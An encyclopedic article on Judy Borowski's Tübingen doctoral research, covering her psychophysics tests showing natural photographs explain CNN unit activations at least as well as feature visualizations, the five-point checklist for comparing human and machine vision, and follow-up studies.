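# Judy Borowski: doctoral research on human and machine vision in Matthias Bethge's lab in Tübingen

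## Borowski's doctorate in Tübingen and the people she worked with

Judy Borowski is a computer scientist who received her doctorate from the University of Tübingen in 2022. She used experiments with human participants to study artificial neural networks for vision. She is known mainly for two tests of feature visualization, a popular technique for making pictures of what a part of a network responds to. She and her colleagues in Matthias Bethge's research group found that these pictures help people predict a network's responses, but that ordinary photographs help at least as much.

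Her thesis, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), is from the university's computer science department. Bethge is the reviewer on record. Her oral examination was on 24 October 2022, and the thesis was published on 2 December. The library catalogue lists it with the same DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) but under the name Judith Borowski, so searches for her need to include both first names. Readily available public sources do not document her earlier degrees or any post she has held since 2022. The publication index entry *Judy Borowski* lists six items, all from 2020 to 2022: the thesis, three papers and two preprints.

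### The basic concepts

Borowski's research concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position of a picture. In a toy example, the network has one filter and the picture is a single row of five pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The filter subtracts each pixel from its neighbour on the right, and the network replaces negative results with zero, so only a step from dark to bright produces a positive response. For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the four responses are 0, 1, 0, 0. This grid of responses (here just a row) is the filter's feature map, and each number in it is an activation. The average, 0.25, is the activation of the whole feature map and measures how strongly it responds to the picture.

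A real CNN learns its filters from examples and stacks them in layers, so filters in later layers work on earlier feature maps instead of pixels. Borowski tested feature visualization on Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, which had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its early layers tend to respond to stripes, colours and textures, and its later layers to parts of objects, such as dog heads, or to whole objects. A person can't tell what a late filter responds to by reading its numbers, so researchers want pictures that show it.

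Feature visualization searches for such a picture by repeatedly changing an image's pixels in the direction that raises the activation. In the toy case, it could end with the stripes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, whose average activation of 0.5 is the highest possible for a row of five pixels. The slides for a conference talk by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) on their paper *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* show a real example developing between step 0 and step 2,048. Picking the photographs with the highest activation from a collection also illustrates a filter, and takes much less work. For the toy filter, such a photograph might show a picket fence.

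Psychophysics, the measurement of perception through controlled tasks, can test whether a person learns anything from either kind of picture. Suppose a participant looks at the stripes and then has to say which of two new photographs, a zebra or a clear sky, also activates the filter strongly. This is a two-alternative forced choice. Participants can't answer "I don't know", so one who guesses is right half the time, and any accuracy reliably above 50% means that the stripes provided some information. Borowski's participants saw more than one example image. A typical trial showed strongly activating images on the right of the screen, weakly activating ones on the left and the two candidates in the middle. On the study's project page, Borowski and her co-authors simplify the question to which candidate is more similar to the images on the right.

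### How the thesis is built

Borowski starts from the spread of deep learning into areas that affect people's lives. She also points to European law, where the GDPR, which governs personal data, and the AI Act add legal weight to the demand that people understand these algorithms. In the abstract she presents three publications on CNNs and still images. All three use human psychophysics, but for two different purposes.

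The first use is direct comparison, in which people and networks do the same task. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020), published in the *Journal of Vision* in 2021, takes this approach. The other use is to measure how much an explanation method helps people. Borowski did this for feature visualization in two papers for leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. In the ICLR paper, on which the talk above was based, participants predicted which image activates a feature map. In the NeurIPS paper, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), they predicted which of two changes to an image alters an activation more.

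The comparison study includes a checklist for designing, running and interpreting comparison experiments. From the other two studies, Borowski concludes that researchers should test widespread intuitions about explanation methods quantitatively, and that a claim about a method must match the experiment behind it.

The repository entry for the thesis, however, lists four venues, including Pacific Graphics 2021, a computer graphics conference. The entry does not identify the fourth paper, but it is almost certainly *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* by Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021), Borowski's only paper from that conference. It contains no controlled experiment on human perception, which may be why she left it out of the abstract.

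### The fourth paper: a tool for confusing networks

The paper introduces Perturber, a web application for finding out which changes to an image cause a CNN to make errors. The user can alter a three-dimensional scene containing a dog or a vehicle in more than 20 ways, mostly with sliders. For example, they can turn the object, blur the background, remove the surface texture or morph the dog into a cat. A dog is a practical choice because 90 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, and many of the network's units specialize in snouts, fur or ears. The program displays the network's top five categories and the activations of selected units next to the scene, and updates both live as the user moves a slider. It can also run two networks side by side, for example the standard Inception V1 and a version with adversarial training, which means training on images that an algorithm has altered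 slightly to cause errors. When Sietzen and colleagues removed the dog's texture, the standard network classified it as a piggy bank and the adversarially trained one classified it as a Siberian husky.

The paper's interesting result is that adversarial training, which is meant to make a network more robust, can make it less so. Five machine-learning researchers tried out Perturber, four of them in video calls of about an hour in which they thought aloud. Three were surprised at how badly the adversarially trained network coped with zooming or rotation, and two found it very sensitive to the background. The sample was small, and three of the five were already co-authors of the paper or became co-authors later. The three co-authors were presumably Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and Borowski, since Stefan Sietzen and Manuela Waldner, both of TU Wien, ran the sessions. The acknowledgements thank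 Roland Zimmermann and Robert Geirhos, two of Borowski's colleagues from Tübingen, for taking part.

Sietzen and colleagues also tested their impressions with measurements, using a different network, ResNet-50. On an existing set of test photographs with misleading backgrounds, the standard version got 22.3% right and the adversarially trained version 12.3%, hardly better than the 11.1% expected from guessing. To test rotation, they rendered four 3D objects from 28 viewpoints each and measured how much the network's scores for its top ten categories changed as the object turned, relative to the spread of its scores over all categories. For three of the four objects, the adversarially trained version's scores changed considerably more than the standard version's.

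The rotation result rests on only four objects. Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs too, so backgrounds may not explain all of the ten-percentage-point gap in the background test. Still, both measurements agree with the participants' remarks, and they come from a different network from the one in the tool.

One participant in the sessions found feature visualizations sometimes hard to interpret, which led to the recommendation that Perturber also show photographs that strongly activate the same unit. The comment is consistent with Borowski's ICLR result, but it can't be counted as independent support because three of the five participants had probably co-written the ICLR paper.

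### The group and the collaborators

Bethge holds a chair in Computational Neuroscience and Machine Learning, which covers both sides of Borowski's topic, human and machine vision. He also directs the Tübingen AI Center, which Bethge Lab's *Two Day Lab Hackathon 2023* (2023) describes as a joint center of the university and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and as part of Germany's national AI strategy. His group has since moved on to AI agents that keep improving with use.

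The International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems (IMPRS-IS) also supported Borowski, as it did Zimmermann and Geirhos. This doctoral program began in 2017 and has sites in Tübingen and Stuttgart. According to Cyber Valley's *2017* (2026), it is the graduate school of Cyber Valley, a network of research institutions, companies and start-ups in AI and robotics. Students stay in their own research groups and meet students from both cities at workshops and seminars. The German Federal Ministry of Education and Research also funded Borowski's work, through a competence center for machine learning in Tübingen.

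Wieland Brendel supervised the ICLR study day to day. He also had the idea of testing whether people can predict the activations of a CNN, which Borowski, Bethge, Brendel and Thomas Wallis then combined with the question of whether people can interpret feature visualizations. Brendel had joined Bethge's group as a postdoctoral researcher, with a diploma in physics from Regensburg and a doctorate in computational neuroscience from the École normale supérieure in Paris. By the time of Borowski's papers he led a team at the Tübingen AI Center, and from 2020 he also led a research group on robust machine learning. According to his group's page, he moved to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in May 2022, a few months before Borowski's examination. He and Bethge had also built a type of network that has access only to small patches of an image, and the *Journal of Vision* study relies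 heavily on it.

Wallis was the specialist in human perception. He worked on the *Journal of Vision* study at the University of Tübingen and had moved to Amazon's office in the city by the time the preprint appeared. On 1 March 2021 he became Professor of Perception at the Technical University of Darmstadt. According to TU Darmstadt's *Perception* page, his group there studies human vision with psychophysics and computational models, and machine vision is a secondary interest. Borowski and most of her other co-authors worked mainly on machine vision. Wallis, Bethge and Brendel share senior authorship of both the *Journal of Vision* and the ICLR paper.

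Zimmermann, who was also at the University of Tübingen, was Borowski's closest collaborator on feature visualization. They are joint first authors of the ICLR paper. According to its list of contributions, he designed and programmed the experiments with Borowski and Judith Schepers, analysed the data with Borowski, and ran the statistical significance tests. He is listed first on the NeurIPS paper.

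Geirhos, also in Tübingen, advised on the ICLR experiments and wrote the first draft of the paper with Borowski and Zimmermann. He had already worked on a similar question. In a much-cited 2019 paper, he and others, including Bethge and Brendel, tested networks on images in which shape suggests one object and texture another, and found that standard CNNs went by the texture. That finding became the starting point of his doctoral thesis, *To err is human?*, which he defended on 16 February 2022 with the vision scientist Felix Wichmann as reviewer. His thesis and Borowski's share their first four keywords (machine vision, human vision, deep learning and psychophysics) but differ in the fifth, which is object recognition for Geirhos and explainability for Borowski. Geirhos compared the decisions of networks with those of people, while Borowski spent two of her three studies on whether people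 can understand what happens inside the network.

Borowski led the remaining study, the comparison of human and machine vision, with Christina Funke, another member of the Tübingen group. They are joint first authors, and both gave their addresses at Bethge's lab for correspondence. Their co-author Karolina Stosio was also affiliated with Volkswagen's machine-learning research lab in Munich. Funke had previously worked on human perception. With Wallis and Bethge, she had published a 2017 paper on a texture model, built from the features of a neural network, that closely matched how textures look to people, and a 2019 paper on images that differ physically but look the same.

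## Comparing human and machine vision: the Journal of Vision study

A person and a neural network may get the same score on a visual task but solve it in different ways. If both can tell cows from camels in photographs, the person may be using the animal's shape and the network the grass or sand behind it. Their scores would not show this difference until they were tested on an image such as a cow on a beach. Unequal scores are just as hard to interpret, because one side may have had more practice or an easier version of the task. Funke and colleagues give a real example of a misleading similarity, the rotating snakes illusion, in which a still picture appears to turn. Other researchers had reproduced the illusion in a neural network, but in people it depends on small eye movements or blinks, and the network had no equivalent of either.

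Other groups were working on the same problem. *Can you hear me now?* (2020), a preprint from Johns Hopkins University, separates comparisons that only set a benchmark for "human-level" performance from subtler ones, such as whether people and machines with equal accuracy make different mistakes. The Tübingen group wanted to know how to design experiments that support conclusions about mechanisms, meaning how a system gets from the image to the answer.

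The project took several years. An early abstract, *Comparing the ability of humans and DNNs to recognise closed contours*, covers only one of the eventual three tasks. Borowski, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception*, combined all three in a short conference paper about common pitfalls. Borowski and Funke share first authorship of the conference paper too, but there Borowski's name comes first, and in the journal article Funke's does. The preprint of April 2020 initially kept the old title, which also appears in The Gradient's *Challenges of Comparing Human and Machine Perception* (2020), the group's essay for a wider audience. By the time the article came out on 16 March 2021, the three pitfalls had become a checklist of five points:

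1. "Isolating implementational or functional properties." People and networks differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to pin a difference in performance on any one of them. The experiment on same-different judgments illustrates this.
2. "Aligning experimental conditions for both systems." People bring a lifetime of seeing to a task, and a network usually brings only its training images. Where researchers can't remove such differences, they should state them and allow for them in the analysis. This is the main lesson of the experiment on small image crops.
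3. "Differentiating between necessary and sufficient mechanisms." A mechanism that works may not be the only one that works, or the one that people use. This point also comes from the same-different experiment.
4. "Testing generalization of mechanisms." Researchers should say which tasks and images a conclusion covers, and test whether it holds beyond them. The contour experiment does this with 15 altered sets of images.
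5. "Resisting human bias." People readily see fear or love in toy vehicles that follow very simple rules, and they can misread a network in the same way. The contour experiment is the main example.

### Closed contours

The contour task is to tell whether a picture contains a closed line. People do this easily, and vision scientists believe people rely on contour integration, linking separate pieces of a line into one shape. Funke and colleagues expected the task to be difficult for CNNs because earlier work suggested that these networks mainly process local details.

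Each image is 256 by 256 pixels and has one main contour of three to nine straight segments, either closed or open. Several distractors of one or two segments, each at least 32 pixels long, surround it. Participants had to pick which of two successive images contained the closed contour, and were right 88.4% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, by training it further on the contour images. The network reached 99.95% accuracy.

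To test whether the network had learned what a closed contour is, the researchers gave it 15 altered versions of the pictures without any more training. It did well on seven of them, including curved outlines and outlines with more segments. Accuracy dropped somewhat on two more and fell almost to guessing on the other six, which had lines of a different width or colour or dashed curves. The researchers mostly assumed, rather than measured, that people would have little trouble with changes such as a thicker line, although their participants did score 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black. In the 2019 version, Borowski and colleagues had also changed the network's answers by altering the brightness of the image so slightly that people could barely see the difference.

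To find out how else one could solve the task, the group used BagNet-33, a variant of ResNet-50 that Brendel and Bethge had built. It examines the image in patches of 33 by 33 pixels and adds up the evidence from them. It can't link pieces of a line across the picture, yet it got close to 90% right. Because the network adds up evidence patch by patch, the researchers could map how much each patch contributed. The patches that revealed the answer contained a short line with a loose end. Such a line had to belong to an open main contour, because the distractors' lines were all too long to fit inside a patch. The team had designed the pictures to avoid statistical cues like this but had missed this one.

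This doesn't explain ResNet-50's success, however. When some distractors had shorter lines, which hides the clue, BagNet-33 failed but ResNet-50 still did well. ResNet-50 was therefore probably using something else, which the experiment doesn't identify. Funke and colleagues also concede that failures on altered pictures can't prove that a network lacks a concept. But they did establish that a high score on these pictures is not evidence of contour integration.

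Later researchers removed such clues more thoroughly. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, filled each picture with 256 small striped patches. In half of the pictures, 12 of the patches line up to form a path. Each of these pictures is paired with one in which the same 12 patches keep their positions but point in random directions, so only the alignment reveals the contour. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the layers of AlexNet, an older and much shallower CNN than ResNet-50, whether a picture contained a contour. Accuracy stayed below 60% when AlexNet was untrained. Training on ImageNet raised the best result to 68%, and fine-tuning on contours raised it to 94.3%. When Doshi and colleagues moved the patches up to 8 pixels off the path, which breaks the alignment but keeps neighbouring patches close together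 and similarly angled, performance dropped almost to chance. That drop is much better evidence of contour integration than a high score alone, and it shows that a CNN can learn it.

In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks learn contour integration without special training. They broke the outlines of everyday objects into fragments and asked 50 people and more than 1,000 models to name the object from 12 options. People were still right half the time with only 35% of the fragments, when guessing would give about 8%. Most models barely beat guessing, even after the researchers fitted a classifier to their outputs with 120 extra training images. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, came close to human performance. Across all the models, accuracy correlated strongly with the size of the training set (0.81),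 while the type of network mattered little.

Lonnqvist and colleagues cite the Tübingen contour experiment as one in which generalization "proved catastrophically difficult". That description is too harsh, because the network generalized to seven of the 15 altered sets. But the results from Lonnqvist's group are consistent with the view that ordinary CNNs of that period did not handle contours as people do.

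### Same or different, and whether feedback is necessary

In a feed-forward network, signals pass through the layers once, from the image to the answer. The brain also has feedback connections, which carry signals from later stages back to earlier ones. Results on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) seemed to show that this feedback matters. In each of the test's 23 problems, the task is to find the rule that separates two groups of pictures of simple outlined shapes. Some rules concern position, such as whether the smaller shape is in the centre of the larger one, and others concern sameness, such as whether two shapes are identical.

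In 2018 Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre reported that feed-forward networks with up to six layers learned the spatial rules but did badly on sameness. A version with an attention mechanism did not have this weakness. They concluded that feedback mechanisms such as attention and working memory are probably important for abstract visual reasoning. Other researchers cited the work to support the broader claim that feed-forward networks can't learn sameness at all.

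Funke and colleagues object that this confuses sufficient mechanisms with necessary ones. A mechanism is sufficient for a task if having it is enough to do the task, and necessary if nothing can do the task without it. The 2018 experiments showed that adding attention was enough to overcome the difficulty in that setup. They could not show that feedback was necessary, because the failure of a few small feed-forward networks is weak evidence that larger ones would also fail. A single feed-forward network that succeeds is enough to refute the claim that feedback is necessary.

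ResNet-50, which is such a network, scored above 90% on every SVRT problem after fine-tuning, including the ones about sameness. It needed only 28,000 training images, compared with the million that Kim, Ricci and Serre had used, although it had already been trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs. With 1,000 training images, it did worse on sameness than on spatial rules. The authors do not conclude from this that humans and machines differ, because nobody knows how a human visual system would do if it had to learn both types of problem from scratch.

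They also point out that the two designs are not clearly distinct. For example, an engineer can write out a network whose feedback loop runs for five steps as a longer feed-forward network with a separate stage for each step. The claim that feedback is necessary therefore needs a more precise meaning before anyone can test it.

These results do not show how people judge sameness. In *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components*, researchers recorded electrical brain activity while participants solved sameness and spatial problems. The signals differed between the two, which the researchers interpret as a sign that judging sameness uses recurrent mechanisms (feedback loops) behind attention and working memory. This is compatible with the ResNet-50 result, since people may use feedback for a task that a machine can do without it.

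The most serious objection is that ResNet-50 may not have learned a general concept of sameness. Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021) points out that Funke and Borowski tested their network only on pictures from the SVRT, so the result is no evidence that deeper CNNs can generalize the concept. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers, cognitive scientists at the University of Bristol, tested four CNNs on pictures from outside the SVRT, some with the same initial settings as the Tübingen network. Drawing the outlines two pixels thick instead of one often reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to barely above chance. Their paper, *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (2022), concludes that current deep CNNs cannot learn same-different relations.

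The objection is fair, and it follows from the fourth point of the group's own checklist. They had tested their contour network on 15 altered sets of pictures but hadn't tested their sameness network on any. They did warn that the result might not hold for other data, and the narrower claim that feedback isn't necessary for solving these 23 problems still holds. In reply to the new findings, Funke agreed that CNNs were apparently still not generalizing the concept, but advised against claiming that deep CNNs in general cannot learn it.

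Funke's caution turned out to be justified. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes the Tübingen result as limited to test images of the same kind as the training images, but reports that networks can generalize more widely. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) returned to the small CNN designs that had failed in 2018, with two, four or six convolutional layers. They used ten same-different tasks, each with its own type of shape, and changed only the training method.

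Ordinary training looks for one set of weights φ that minimizes the total error over all tasks, the sum of L_t(φ). Gupta and colleagues used meta-learning, which looks for good starting weights θ instead. It minimizes the sum of L_t(θ − α∇L_t(θ)), where each term is the error on one task after the network has taken one learning step of size α on that task. This favours starting weights that capture what the tasks have in common. All three networks stayed close to 50% on most tasks with ordinary training, but the six-layer network was almost perfect with meta-learning on the same images.

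The researchers then left one type of shape out of the training and tested the network on it. Accuracy was around 95% or higher for seven of the ten types and above chance even for the hardest. The network practises on a few labelled examples before it answers, so it has some help in generalizing. Still, the result is strong evidence that the earlier failures were due to the training and not to the feed-forward design.

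Later research extended to vision-language models, which process both images and text. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT, Claude and Gemini models and three open-source families match pictures by the objects in them or by the relation between the objects. Larger and more capable models matched by relation more often, which resembles a shift in child development. Inside the models, the researchers found an early circuit that groups images by surface features and competes with a later one that groups them by relation. Such measurements are closer to the checklist's recommendations than another accuracy score would be, because they concern the mechanism directly.

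### Recognizing small crops of a picture

The last experiment re-examines a claim that people are sensitive to fine details in a way that machines are not. In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until more than half of the participants could no longer name the object. At some point a tiny further reduction made recognition drop sharply rather than gradually. If 90% of people recognize the smallest recognizable crop and 20% recognize the next one down, the "recognition gap" is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for machine vision algorithms on the same crops. Ullman's team concluded that human vision uses features that are critical for recognition and that the models of the time lacked.

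But people had selected those crops in a search for the exact point at which human recognition breaks down, and there is no reason to expect a machine's recognition to break down at the same point. Funke and colleagues therefore ran a new search based on the machine's recognition. They started with a whole image that BagNet-33 recognized with a probability above 0.5, made slightly smaller or coarser versions of it, kept the one with the highest probability, and repeated this until every new version fell below 0.5. They then subtracted the highest probability among these final versions from the probability for the last version above 0.5. Ullman's team had used the lowest-scoring version instead, which gives a larger gap, so the new measure was stricter.

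BagNet-33 had an average gap of 0.99 on the images from the original study, and its gap was also large on a selection of ImageNet photographs. The supposed difference in sensitivity had come from the choice of crops. People and the network do still differ in which crops they depend on. The authors note that an earlier study had found only a small gap for people on crops selected by a machine. By the reasoning of Ullman's team, this would lead to the absurd conclusion that people lack features critical for recognition.

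One limit of the evidence is that BagNet-33 is an unusual network, made for small patches, though the 2019 paper had found a similarly strong gap with VGG, a conventional CNN. The human and machine gaps are also not quite the same quantity. The human gap is a drop in the share of people who recognize the object, while the machine gap is a drop in one network's confidence, which can jump from almost 1 to almost 0. I would therefore not read much into the machine gap (0.99) being larger than the human gap (0.71).

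 The comparison supports a sharp drop in both, not a sharper one in the machine.

A later paper, *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, uses the same kind of search instead to find out how large the features that CNNs rely on are. It looks for the smallest crops of sketches that the networks can still recognize. Its scrambling tests suggest that even for sketches, which have little texture, these features cover at most about 4–5% of the image.

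### Comparing errors instead of scores

The checklist covers how to set up and interpret a comparison, but not what to measure. Robert Geirhos, Borowski's colleague in Tübingen, and others proposed checking whether people and networks fail on the same individual images, in addition to comparing their accuracy. Two systems with 80% accuracy may fail on the same images or on entirely different ones, and only failing on the same images suggests that they use a similar strategy.

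Geirhos and others later applied this measure to 52 models. According to Machine Learning for Science (2022), standard networks made many more errors than people on distorted images, and failed on very different images than people did. Networks with extremely large training sets matched or beat human accuracy and, to some degree, began to fail on the same images as people. The amount of training data mattered more than the type of network, which the researchers had not expected.

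Lonnqvist and colleagues decided not to compare errors on their fragmented outlines because the measure is noisy and can require hundreds of trials per condition, and they had 20 conditions. Instead, they used plain accuracy and made the task hard enough that people could not score close to 100% on the fragmented pictures.

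## Testing feature visualizations against natural images: the ICLR study

In the second study of her thesis, Borowski moved from comparing people with networks to measuring how well people can understand a network. She tested feature visualization, a method that dates from 2009. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published a popular version in 2017, and by 2020 Olah and others were basing detailed studies of Inception V1 on the images it produced. They held that "features can be rigorously studied and understood".

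Other researchers were not convinced, and Borowski and colleagues collect their reasons in the paper. Plain optimization gives noisy pictures, so developers add constraints that make the result look more natural. A beautiful picture might therefore reflect the constraints more than the network. Publications often show hand-picked examples, and in 2015 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte questioned whether such examples represent the rest of the network. A picture of what activates a unit most can also miss features that activate it to only 70% of the maximum, and some units respond strongly to several unrelated things. Adversarial examples raise a more radical worry. They fool a network with changes too slight for people to notice, which suggests that the features the network uses might be invisible to people.

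Borowski's group was the first to test whether feature visualizations help people predict the activations of units in the middle of a network. Earlier experiments with human participants had tested explanations of a network's final decision, such as the category it picks.

The group released a preprint in October 2020. That December, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) presented a shorter version, *Natural Images Are More Informative for Interpreting CNN Activations*, at a NeurIPS workshop on vision in humans and machines. The full paper followed at ICLR in May 2021. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Borowski led the project, designed the pilot study, and ran the experiments with help from Judith Schepers.

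### A trial, step by step

One of the feature maps in the experiment seems to respond to small details such as eyes. In a trial with synthetic images, the participant sees nine reference images on the right that activate the feature map strongly and nine on the left that activate it weakly. The two query images in the middle are photographs, and one shows a frog. Both sets of reference images contain eyes, along with earthy colours on the right and limb-like shapes on the left, so the frog could match either set.

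The participant answers by clicking a number from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident) next to one of the photographs. A black frame marks the choice, and then a green frame marks the correct answer, which here is the frog. There is no time limit. For this feature map, eight of ten participants answered correctly when the reference images were synthetic and nine of ten when they were photographs, although the participants did not all see the same pictures.

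Feedback after every trial let participants learn, and lay participants in particular said it helped them find new strategies. The lay participants had received a simplified explanation, in which the strongly activating images were the "favorite images" of a computer program.

### The two experiments

The researchers wanted to know how helpful feature visualizations can be at best, so they made success as likely as possible. For each feature map of Inception V1, they ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by activation and took the query images and natural reference images from the two ends of the ranking. Because of a programming error, the strongly activating query images in trials with nine reference images came from ranks 91 to 110 instead of the very top, but these were still in the top 0.25%.

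Experiment I had ten participants, all familiar with CNNs. It covered 45 feature maps, 36 chosen at random and nine hand-picked because they looked easy to interpret, mostly from a selection Olah's team had published. Every participant did the task with synthetic reference images, with natural ones, and with none.

Experiment II had 23 participants (10 experts and 13 lay people) and used 80 randomly chosen feature maps. The researchers also varied how they presented the reference images, showing either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones.

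Participants were paying attention. In some trials, one query image was a copy of a reference image, which made the answer obvious. Participants missed only 2 of 180 such trials in Experiment I and 13 of 736 in Experiment II.

### Photographs helped more

The table gives the share of correct answers, with a margin of two standard errors.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, nine strong and nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
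| Experiment II, nine strong and nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Experiment II, one strong | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

(For a single synthetic image, the abstract gives 65% and the results section 64%.)

Without reference images, participants in Experiment I performed close to chance, so the query images alone provided little information about the answer. This condition is a baseline for measuring how much the reference images help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI systems), defines the usefulness of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with it minus the probability without it. By that measure, synthetic images added roughly 30 percentage points in Experiment I and photographs roughly 40.

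Raw accuracy understates the gap between synthetic images and photographs, because lucky guesses raise the lower score more. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. Under this simple model, the 82% accuracy with synthetic images corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of trials and guessing in 36%, while the 92% accuracy with photographs corresponds to knowing it in 84% and guessing in 16%.

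They were also faster with photographs, by about 3.7 seconds on correctly answered trials, and much more often very confident.

The ranking is more reliable than the headline figure of 82% for synthetic images. When the researchers repeated the same presentation in Experiment II, accuracy with photographs hardly changed, but accuracy with synthetic images was ten points lower. Experiment II used 80 feature maps, of which 60 were new and none were hand-picked, and gave participants fewer trials per condition, which may explain part of the drop. Even under these favourable conditions, 82% is probably too high as a general estimate for synthetic images.

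Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images in most layers of the network, but not for every feature map. For one feature map, only four of ten participants were right with synthetic images, compared with nine of ten with photographs. For another, these numbers were reversed. The researchers' impression was that feature maps are hard when the reference images are too diverse to suggest a common theme. Easy feature maps tended to show clear shapes or parts of objects. The researchers admit that they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and that they don't know how participants did it.

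### Experts, hand-picked examples and first impressions

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, experts did no better than lay people (p = 0.44), though with groups this small, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. But both groups did better with photographs, and the result encouraged the researchers to suggest that future studies could recruit many lay participants online.

Hand-picked feature maps had no significant advantage when synthetic images (p = 0.18) and photographs (p = 0.59) were tested separately, but they did when both were analysed together (p = 0.035). Borowski and colleagues conclude that any effect of hand-picking is small. This partly answers Kriegeskorte's concern, since people could also use pictures of randomly chosen feature maps. However, the comparison included only nine hand-picked ones.

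Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were. Before the main task, they saw synthetic images and photographs for three feature maps and rated how well the synthetic images explained the photographs, on a scale from −100 to +100. The ratings varied widely and averaged near zero. In Experiment II, participants rated the same images again at the end, and the average rose significantly for only one of the three feature maps. In interviews, a few said that the synthetic images were exhausting to understand, and four found their first gut feeling more reliable than further thought.

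### Did photographs have an unfair advantage?

Photographs may have helped participants more because the query images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test because people mainly want to know how a network behaves on them. They add that supporters of feature visualization often say synthetic images show more precisely what a unit responds to because they don't have to look like real photographs. If so, this precision should have helped participants predict responses to photographs, but it did not help them enough to beat the baseline.

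This is a good defence of the practical conclusion. To guess which photographs in a collection will activate a unit, it makes sense to look at the ones that activate it most. But the reply doesn't establish what participants learned about the unit. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' snouts. Nine photographs of dogs will also show fur, collars and lawns, and a participant who picks the query image with a dog on a lawn will be right even without having noticed the snout. A synthetic image might isolate the snout and still lead to more mistakes, because it looks less like the query image.

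Separating these possibilities requires query images that differ mainly in the feature itself. Borowski's next study came closer to this by covering up parts of a photograph. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* thanks commenters on the ICLR paper, including Olah, for stimulating that work.

The synthetic reference images also activated the feature maps about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. The researchers tried stopping the optimization once a synthetic image produced as much activation as a photograph, but the resulting images had low contrast and hardly showed any meaningful features. They therefore kept the strongly activating images, which are also the kind people use in practice.

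Another limitation is that the query images came from opposite extremes of activation. A person who can tell a photograph that activates a unit very strongly from one that activates it very weakly may still be unable to judge the thousands in between. The authors chose this design deliberately and warned that the result might not hold for less extreme query images or other visualization methods. They also left open whether people would do best with synthetic and natural images together, as Olah's team had suggested in 2017.

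### The same task on newer and larger networks

Two later studies by members of the Tübingen group reached similarly sceptical conclusions. Vision scientists are particularly interested in the question because they use neural networks as models of the brain's visual system, and a model should offer some insight as well as good predictions. Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) therefore tried to establish an upper limit on what feature visualizations reveal, using an experiment in which participants had to match five sets of natural images. They stated their conclusion in the title of their conference abstract, *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*.

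In a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used Borowski's task on nine networks to test whether units are easier to understand in bigger networks or in networks trained on more data. This seemed plausible because networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and a larger network has more units, so it has less need to use one unit for several features. The networks ranged from Inception V1, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers a network learns), to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

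More than 1,900 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for paid online tasks. They saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images, as in Borowski's main condition. About 30 people judged each unit.

Scale did not improve participants' accuracy. With photographs, they were right about 80% of the time for all the networks, and did slightly worse on the newest designs than on Inception V1, which was almost a decade old. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images in every network for which the researchers compared the two. One of these networks had undergone adversarial training, which some researchers had expected to produce better feature visualizations. Its visualizations were better than those from the standard version of the same network, but photographs were still far more helpful. Borowski's ranking of photographs above synthetic images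 therefore does not depend on Inception V1 or on a small group of participants in a laboratory.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the limitation that Borowski's group had pointed out, using two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the reference images the same but took the query images from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the most extreme activations. These query images still activate a unit more strongly than almost all others, but accuracy fell sharply with reference photographs and almost to chance with synthetic references. The task became harder still at the 95th and 85th percentiles, which they tested only with reference photographs.

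The researchers checked whether the harder query images might activate a unit for a different reason from the reference images, in which case nobody could be expected to match them. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top end. This makes that explanation less likely, but a unit could still respond to different features at different strengths. Units that were easy with extreme query images were also not reliably easy with less extreme ones. The high scores in the original experiment are therefore weak evidence of how well people understand a unit's behaviour as a whole.

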